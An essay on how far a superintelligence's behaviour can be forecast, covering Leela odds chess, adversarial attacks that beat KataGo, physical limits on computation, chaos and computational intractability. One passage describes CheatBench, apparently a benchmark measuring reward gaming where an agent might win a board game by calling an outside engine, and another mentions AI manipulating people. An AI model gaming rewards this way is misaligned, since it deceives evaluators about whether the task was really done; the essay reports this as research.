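Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess engine far stronger than any human, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same holds for AIs that steer the real world. As these AIs get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict "that they'll reach whatever destination they were steering toward".

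The forecast about Stockfish is safe because we know its goal and the rules, neither player can do anything outside the game, and many games show that Stockfish is the better player. Outside chess, a forecaster may have none of this.

We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers chose it and the rules define what counts as winning. The claim that a real-world AI "will get what it wants" doesn't specify a goal. It is equally consistent with a world without disease and Bostrom's universe of park benches, so it predicts almost nothing until somebody specifies the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need further premises to forecast human extinction. Arbital suggests one way to infer the goal. If a short description covers what an agent's actions have led to so far, we can guess that this is its goal and expect more of the same. That works best when the agent's situation stays the same.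 An employee who has worked hard for ten years may love the job or may be waiting for a pension, and her boss may not find out which until she qualifies for the pension.

A forecaster who knows the rules can tell which goals are achievable. In chess, for example, no player can checkmate with only a king. The laws of physics rule out some goals in the real world, but nobody has a complete set of rules for markets, politics or the moods of a crowd. An AI may be pursuing a goal that no amount of intelligence could achieve, in which case it will fail.

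The ban on moves outside the game mostly protects Stockfish. Without it, a losing opponent could switch off the computer, and Stockfish couldn't stop her. A superintelligence and its opponents would have no such ban, so both would have options that no forecaster had listed. Having more options usually favors whoever is better at finding them, so the smarter side may be more likely to get its way. But records of past contests become a poorer guide to how likely that is.

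People who test AI agents already face this question. *CheatBench* (2026) measures reward gaming, or collecting the reward for a task without doing it as intended. In one task, an agent has to win from a favorable chess or Go position against a strong engine (Stockfish for chess, KataGo for Go). The agent cannot run shell commands or browse the web, but it can open files, make API requests and reset the game up to six times, and the instructions do not explicitly forbid help from an engine. Anyone who forecasts the result from playing strength alone is assuming that the agent will only play the game.

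A superintelligence is more skilled than humans by definition, but we would still need evidence that a particular machine meets that definition, and of how big its lead would be in a particular contest. An Elo forecast of 0.99 is based on the results of recorded games, and nobody has such a record for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Even in chess and Go, where the records are excellent, forecasts based on skill can fail if the stronger side starts with too little material or has a weakness that doesn't show in its record.

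### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

A new AI might be much cleverer than its opponents but own very little. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with a piece missing, shows how far skill can make up for having less. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, for odds games.

At first, Leela Chess Zero's skill at ordinary chess was not enough to beat a grandmaster when it started without a knight. In March 2024, David Navara played ten games against a version that used a network trained for normal chess, winning six and losing two. By December the team had a network trained for odds. Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game against it, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). According to a post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds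 and its creators*, the developers tune the bots against a program that simulates a human grandmaster or master, so the improvement came partly from a better model of the mistakes people make.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, has reported many of the results since then. They appear in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and in his posts to two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

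| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 8.5–0.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
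| Its queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Its queen | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | 1 minute | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge at that time limit, although international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games. Benjamin, who won his match, had advised IBM's team when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

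Kaufman writes that for decades it was obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game, but that the games in Jerusalem made this much less obvious. He measured how closely the players' moves matched an engine's. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the positions complicated, and its opponents gave back their advantage through one serious error and several small ones. Leela could not have won without those errors, and a superintelligence that started without a rook would also lose to an opponent who made none.

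The time allowed matters about as much as the missing piece. In three-minute games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman converts this into a performance rating of 2909, the rating at which the Elo formula would have predicted that score. The rook-odds players in Jerusalem had an average rating of 2166, which is 743 points lower, so a forecaster who relied on the 2909 would have expected Leela to score about 30.5 out of 31. It scored 22, a performance rating of 2321. Leela played without a rook in both cases, but the players in Jerusalem had an hour and a half to work out how to use their extra rook. Many of them were also young and probably better than their ratings, which would account for a little of the gap.

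Even Leela's goal was easy to get slightly wrong. In Jerusalem, its performance rating was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field. Kaufman attributes this to the bot's settings, which are designed for an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds. With these settings, the bot will often allow a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger players declined them and often lost. A spectator who thought Leela always played for a win would have been puzzled by its draws with the weaker players.

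Kaufman now estimates that in slow games Leela is an even match for a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. He can estimate this because the odds bots have played more than a million games. Nobody has comparable data on how much intelligence it takes to make up for a given lack of money, territory or machinery. The chess results suggest that people underestimate how much skill can help the side with less, especially when the other side has to act quickly. But we can't infer from them how an AI with very few resources would fare against people who had a great many and took their time. Unlike chess pieces, real resources can also change hands, so an AI that started with nothing might earn, borrow or steal some.

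### How weak programs beat KataGo

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and can capture a group of enemy stones by enclosing it. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use the copy's neural network to predict its replies.

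Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program searches. The team estimated that this much search made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which could take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

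The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network misjudged whether such rings were safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversaries were poor at Go and lost to human amateurs, yet KataGo scored below 0.03 against them. The Elo system cannot represent this result, because it gives each player a single number. Suppose that KataGo leads a good amateur by 800 points, which is probably too few, and that the amateur leads the adversary by any margin. KataGo must then lead the adversary by more than 800 points, which gives it an expected score of at least 0.99.

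Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot, which was the better player, nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anybody.

KataGo's goal was known, the rules were fixed, and the adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any player. KataGo's record misled the forecaster because it came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and none of them had been trained to find its blind spots. Against everyone else the forecast had held up well. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had found the trick. Training the second adversary also took about 14% as much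 computing power as training KataGo. Humans might not have a frozen copy of a superintelligence to practise on, although they might have an earlier or similar system. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program no longer lost to the original adversary, but that new adversaries could still beat it. One won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from taking one back. Another used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536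 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defenses. First, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo against it. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They then built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, to see whether the network type was the problem. An attacker beat that program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The defenses made attacks require more computing power, and more search usually helped, but a trained attacker could still beat every system they tested.

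Evidence from other games is mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes opponents trained to exploit fixed copies of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents gained about 1 unit per game against an early copy and about 0.25 against later ones, so the agent became harder to exploit with practice. In the fighting game Street Fighter, however, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an exploiter learned to win more than half its games against agents from every training method compared.

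A superintelligence might not keep such a weakness for long. KataGo does not learn from a game it has lost, so the same trick works on it again. Novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation, and a system that learned as easily from its own defeats would probably fall for it only a few times, though a forecast that it would win the first of those games would still be wrong.

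## What limits does physics set on any computing system?

A forecast based on skill can fail when the record behind it is misleading, as KataGo's was, but one based on physical law needs no record of past contests because the law applies to every agent, however clever. Nielsen proposed in 1998 that people start by identifying what physical law rules out. Physicists have worked out several such limits for computers, including how much energy they need, how fast they can run, how much they can store and how quickly their parts can communicate. A superintelligence would need some kind of hardware, so the same limits would apply to it.

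### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, such as 0 and 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this always releases at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

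*Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd, explains why erasing information produces heat. At the smallest scale, the laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. If a 0 and a 1 both become a 0, the difference between them has to remain somewhere else. If it remains in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise, the difference ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

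*The thermodynamic cost of reliability and low temperatures* points out that the formula assumes the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit also falls with temperature. A computer at 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature, although on Earth the refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

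Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's principle with a one-bit memory made of a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighboring traps. As they erased the bit more and more slowly, the average heat released settled at Landauer's minimum. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result consistent with that minimum for bits stored in tiny magnets. The principle still has critics. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews their objections and describes a scheme that erases memory by using up angular momentum instead of energy.

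### A one-gigawatt data center

At 300 K, one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. A data center that draws 1 GW (10^9 joules a second), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

To compare this limit with real machines, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers an operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the operation erases eight, and intermediate steps bring the total to about ten. At ten bits per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought estimates that current AI chips perform about 10^13 per joule.

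Supercomputers that work with longer, more precise numbers perform fewer operations per joule. KAIROS, a French machine, led the June 2026 efficiency ranking by TOP500 (2026) with about 73 billion 64-bit operations per joule.

Ordinary (CMOS) chips will probably stop getting more efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy that these chips lose in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, because random heat could flip it, so they allowed 10 to 100 times as much. Their central estimate was that the best possible CMOS chip would be about 200 times as efficient as chips at the time, though this estimate is very uncertain.

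| Hardware | Operations per joule | Operations per second from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, 64-bit (TOP500) | 7.3 × 10^10 | 7.3 × 10^19 |
| Current AI chips (Forethought) | about 10^13 | about 10^22 |
| Best ordinary chip, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit (Forethought) | about 3 × 10^19 | about 3 × 10^28 |

The operations differ in precision, so the rows are only roughly comparable. By Forethought's figures, AI chips use about three million times Landauer's minimum energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* puts the factor for modern computers at a billion, but the factor depends heavily on what one counts. Based on the energy figures that Ho and colleagues list, switching a logic gate takes 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum, and sending a bit to another chip takes 350 million to 3.5 billion times.

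According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware has become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years and a three-million-fold improvement about 44. The nearer limit applies only to one way of building chips, so inventing another way could get past it.

### How fast can a computer run?

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how many distinct states a physical system can pass through in a second. Two states are distinct if some measurement could always tell them apart. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy, and the state becomes distinct from what it was only when those parts have moved far enough out of step. This takes at least

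t = h / 4E

where E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this speed. One that runs through a long series of different states can manage only half of it, or 2E/h states a second. An extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 a second.

Lloyd applied the bound to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, which he called the "ultimate laptop". He assumed it could use all the energy in its mass, which is 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc². With that much energy, the bound allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, about 5 × 10^28 times what the gigawatt data center can do with current AI chips.

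Such a laptop is unlikely ever to be built. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of faulty bits as it corrected errors. Lloyd calculated that even with one error in 10^10 operations, the laptop would have to give off 4 × 10^26 W of heat, slightly more than the Sun, from a volume the size of a milk carton. He concluded that it would have to run more slowly. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on each atomic nucleus might perform 10^40 operations a second, but reading out its memory through a single fast connection would take thousands of years.

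Lloyd's figure also assumes that every operation moves the computer to a distinct state, because Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits only how fast a system can move between distinct states. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a theoretical quantum computer that doesn't meet this assumption, though it is consistent with the theorem. Its state is a broad wave spread over many stages of the calculation at once. As the wave moves, the computer completes the whole calculation while passing through only about three distinct states, however many steps there are. Jordan argued that a limit on speed needs further assumptions, such as limits on how tightly bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them, but he didn't conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. It is also unknown whether his design could tolerate noise.

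### How much can a computer store?

In the early 1980s the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the information in any region of space. He wanted to protect the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls. If a small object could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole might make the total go down. In bits, his bound is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

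where R is the region's radius, E is the energy inside it (including the energy of its mass), ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light.

For a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, this gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate for his laptop, based on the radiation that could fill it, was only 2 × 10^31 bits. Squeezing the kilogram into a smaller space lowers the limit, because R shrinks while E stays the same. A laptop compressed into a black hole would hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, which is exactly what the bound permits and about as much as 240 large hard drives.

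The Bekenstein bound is less secure than its formula suggests. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), it fails under some natural definitions of energy and entropy. Horacio Casini's *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008) gives definitions under which one version can be proved. But *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) describes the general claim that the bound limits how much information matter can carry as "folklore rather than established fact". In the communication system Hayden and Wang studied, ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but a weaker quantum resource called zero-bits did not until they restricted the sender's space and energy as well as the receiver's.

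### Sending a signal around the Earth

No signal can travel faster than light, about 300,000 km a second, which is slow compared with how quickly computers operate. Ho and colleagues note that light travels 16 cm in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal took to cross the machine.

Half the Earth's circumference is about 20,000 km, so a signal that follows the surface needs at least 67 ms to reach the far side. An H100 completes about 120 million cycles in that time, and another 120 million before a reply can arrive.

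People on opposite sides of the world can talk by phone despite this delay, and a planet-wide mind could likewise hold one conversation at human speed. But if its parts thought as fast as their hardware allowed, each would have to do most of its work without input from distant parts. We can therefore predict that such a mind would work in partly separate parts, each with slightly outdated information about the others. We can't infer that the parts would disagree, because they might share goals and agree in advance on what each would do. A superintelligence might also avoid most of the delay by fitting into one building.

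### Heating the planet

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and a planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) asks whether waste heat limits the growth of any technological species on its planet. It quotes a 1961 calculation by the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who found that human waste heat would rival the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time.

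The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 W of sunlight and radiates about the same amount. A perfect radiator of the Earth's size would do this at 255 K, which physicists call the Earth's effective temperature. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because of the greenhouse effect. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if machines added another 1.2 × 10^17 W, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much, at a temperature of

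255 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K

That is 48 degrees hotter. People now use about 2 × 10^13 W of power, so reaching this point would require a 6,000-fold increase. At 2% growth a year, that would take about 440 years.

Data centers have been growing much faster than that. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the record started at 1 GW and kept doubling at that rate, then after about 22 years one data center would give off heat as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun. The trend therefore has to slow or stop before then, though this calculation doesn't show what will stop it or how soon.

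The heat limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as energy from fusion or from solar panels in orbit. Panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Nobody can release this much extra heat on Earth while letting in the usual sunlight and keeping the present temperature. But a superintelligence could reflect some sunlight away or put its computers in space, and depending on its goals, it might accept a hotter planet.

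### What the limits rule out

Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations in its history. A row of 400 on-off switches has 2^400 possible settings, or about 2.6 × 10^120. Even a computer made from all the matter in the universe and running since the Big Bang could not have tried every setting one at a time.

This rules out one method, but other methods might still reach the same result. For example, a superintelligence that couldn't try every combination on a safe might still get in by noticing that most combinations can't work, drilling through the door or persuading the owner to open it.

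Physical limits rule out very few of the systems that people might build in the next few decades. Forethought estimates that chips could become about a million times more efficient and that AI could use about 100,000 times more energy without leaving the Earth. Together, these increases would allow 10^11 times as much computing as today. A forecaster who knew only this limit couldn't say whether a system built in 2035 would have ten times or a million times the computing power of today's largest.

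Physics limits the number of operations a computer can perform, but better software can accomplish more with the same number. For example, a good chess program beats a bad one on an identical computer. Forethought suggests that better software could bring a further 10^12-fold improvement. The estimate rests partly on comparing the computing used to train AI with what a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, which is a much weaker basis than thermodynamics. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the possible improvement is in software, where these physical limits don't apply.

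### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer may not have to erase much. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat, but Lloyd recounts how this proved wrong.

Only some logical operations lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. But a gate invented by Tommaso Toffoli can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs, passes on the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs.

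In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps like this one. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing information and released far less heat than kT ln 2.

The gigawatt data center's limit of 3.5 × 10^29 applies to erasures, and a reversible computer could perform more operations than that. It would still produce some heat, because correcting errors means erasing information about them. This is why Lloyd's laptop would outshine the Sun even though its logic is reversible. Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to waste little energy, and the speed of light delays their signals as it does in any other computer. Ho and colleagues left such circuits out of their estimate because using them would require a substantial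 redesign of today's chips. A forecaster can say that erasing a random bit at room temperature will always take at least Landauer's minimum energy, but should not infer a maximum amount of thinking per watt from this.

### Undiscovered physics

Vinge replied to Benford that some barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions, and this could apply to any of these limits. A superintelligence might discover physics we don't know and use it to do what we consider impossible.

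New physics might change these limits, but new theories usually keep the predictions of the old ones wherever people have tested them thoroughly. Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but engineers still design bridges with Newton's equations. New physics can also add restrictions, as relativity did when it introduced a maximum speed. Similarly, Rodolfo Gambini, Rafael Porto and Jorge Pullin argued in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum computing speed by a factor of a thousand if the computer works on many things in parallel, and by a factor of a billion if it works on one thing at a time.

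Some of these limits are less certain than others. Experiments have directly tested the speed of light and Landauer's principle, but Lloyd acknowledges that calculating the exact memory capacity of his hypothetical laptop would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

The history of these limits also suggests that the main danger is misreading known physics. Researchers refuted von Neumann's guess, showed that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and found an exception to the general reading of Bekenstein's bound, all without discovering a new law. In each case, people had drawn too strong a conclusion from laws they already knew. A superintelligence would probably be better than we are at finding such mistakes, so when we say that physics rules something out, it is safest to claim no more than the supporting theorem or experiment shows.

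The objection makes little difference to near-term forecasts. A chip that uses three million times Landauer's minimum has enormous room to improve even if the true minimum is ten times higher than we think. A superintelligence would also have to discover the new physics and build something that used it before it could do anything we had ruled out.

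## What could a superintelligence not know or not do quickly?

The limits on energy and signal speed allow computers far more powerful than today's. Even those computers could not answer some questions, because the answer depends on details too fine to measure, takes too many steps to work out, or isn't contained in the data. And a machine that knew exactly what to do might still have to wait for a cell to divide or for someone to sign an approval form.

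### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits prediction in a way that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Their standard example is the weather. After about ten days, they write, the best simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

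The research project AI Impacts calculates the upper limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

1. The ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the disk's center by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
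2. It bounces off at the same angle on the other side, so its direction changes by 2θ.
3. Suppose the ball's real line differs from the predicted one by a tiny distance db. The angle is then wrong by dθ = db / (R cos θ), and the new direction is wrong by 2dθ.
4. The next disk is at least L away. By the time the ball gets there, the error has grown to at least 2L dθ, which is at least (2L/R) db. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5.

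Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the player places the ball to within 10^−10 m, about the width of an atom, the error is 0.2 mm after nine bounces, 5 mm after 11 and 2.4 cm after 12. An error of 2.4 cm is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk may miss it.

Better instruments help only a little. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict its path for four bounces. Knowing the position a million times more precisely adds only eight more bounces.

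The ball's position could in principle be known more precisely than an atom's width, contrary to what AI Impacts says. AI Impacts cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors already register movements smaller than a proton in 40-kilogram mirrors. For an 80-gram ball rolling at a meter a second, the quantum limit is nearer 6 × 10^−18 m, and the same calculation then gives about 22 bounces, more than AI Impacts claims. Vibration and rough surfaces would spoil the prediction sooner on any real table. Predicting 100 bounces would take a precision of about 10^−72 m, which is far finer than the quantum limit allows.

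Some chaotic systems are still predictable on average, such as a region's climate or the air in an office, but Heninger and Johnson note that in messier systems the statistics may also drift unpredictably.

Human affairs also seem to have a prediction horizon, though nobody can calculate it as neatly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) discusses an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that uncertainty builds up until more computing power is no use, which limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason to think humans are close to it. His evidence is a forecasting contest on questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. Error scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. In the first year the best amateurs, known as superforecasters,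 scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

These questions were about events less than a couple of years ahead. Sotala reports that over longer periods, an earlier study found that political experts did no better than people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the 20th century, because it depended on the sex of the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A superintelligence could probably predict much further ahead than a superforecaster in some matters, but hardly further in others.

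### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players can't predict how the ball will bounce. AI Impacts observes that they instead catch it on a flipper and aim for ramps that score points and return it, avoiding the parts of the board where it moves chaotically. Readers who commented on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on LessWrong made a more general objection, that a clever agent would choose plans that didn't rely on unpredictable things or would push the chaotic system toward the outcome it wanted. People likewise cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by building roofs that work whatever the forecast.

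Chaos even makes a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. Suppose a device could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it with an accuracy of a tenth of a millimeter. Each nudge would bring the ball within about half a millimeter of its target on the next disk, and this would work for any number of bounces because the errors would not build up. In the 1980s NASA used small burns and repeated passes of the Moon to send an old satellite through the tail of a comet that it didn't have enough fuel left to reach directly.

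But the device has to keep tracking the ball. If it loses track, the error from its last nudge grows, and after about four bounces the ball could be anywhere. An agent that wanted a dry Saturday in three months would need enough sensors to track the atmosphere, enough equipment to keep pushing it until then, and enough understanding of it to know which pushes would help.

Opponents make steering harder. One commenter pointed out that opponents with faster reactions than the agent's can cancel its pushes with much less intelligence than it took to plan them, and can base their choices on random numbers that the agent can't influence. Some goals also have no robust plan, such as winning a bet on the temperature in Oslo on a certain day next year.

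Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would react. But a human swindler who talks to his victim every day doesn't need such predictions, because he can watch how she responds and adjust his story. Chaos would be a better defense against a plan that relied on a single remark to change what she did a year later.

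### Problems that take too many steps

Some problems contain no uncertainty but still can't be solved in practice, because the number of steps grows too fast as the problem gets larger. A computer could eventually solve all of them, unlike the halting problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³, and they call this class of problems P. If the number of steps is 2^n instead, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

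For some problems this kind of growth is proven. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time, so some problems need exponentially many steps whatever program one writes. Nielsen's 1998 example, Succinct Circuit Value, is one of them. Another is chess on an n-by-n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. Nielsen wrote that the result for his problem also covers quantum computers. Most experts expect this to be true, but nobody has proved that the problem needs exponential time even on ordinary computers that can use random numbers.

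Many more claims depend on the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions can be checked quickly. For example, it is easy to check that a route visits 1,000 towns in under 20,000 km, but finding such a route may take an enormous search. If the conjecture is true, some problems in NP have no fast method. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize offered since 2000. Thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design are linked so that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If the conjecture is false, a superintelligence might find such a method, and many forecasts about what it couldn't compute would fail together.

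The theorems also describe how hard the hardest cases become as problems get larger. They don't apply to chess on the usual 64 squares, and a problem can be intractable in general even though people can solve the cases they care about. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Intractability will rarely stop an agent that is satisfied with a good answer. A delivery company, for example, would be happy with a route one percent longer than the best, which is usually much easier to find.

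Codes are an exception, because an almost correct key is useless. But the encryption that protects most internet traffic depends on conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP, and a large quantum computer could break several common types. The one-time pad is secure without any such conjecture. The sender combines the message with a random key as long as the message and never uses the key again. The result is equally consistent with every possible message of that length, so a superintelligence that intercepted it would still need the key, however much computing power it had.

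### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people greatly underestimate how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data. He imagined a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second, either bright or dim. After about seven weeks, the flickers add up to 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. Scientists study it for ten years before the next grid arrives. They work out that the grids show objects moving in an unfamiliar kind of space, then work out the physics of that space, and eventually outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent the message.

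From this Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not prefer it to Newton's theory. He agreed that there is a theoretical limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But a photograph contains millions of bits, and the equations of a physical theory fit into a few thousand.

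titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits are repetitive or irrelevant. Once 20 frames have shown an apple speeding up at a constant rate, the next 2,000 add almost nothing. A webcam also can't see the thing that matters. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 × 10^−12 newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a nanometer (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic). What the camera shows is two apples falling side by side, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract each other. To believe in Newton's gravity, the machine would have to suppose that an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lay out of view.

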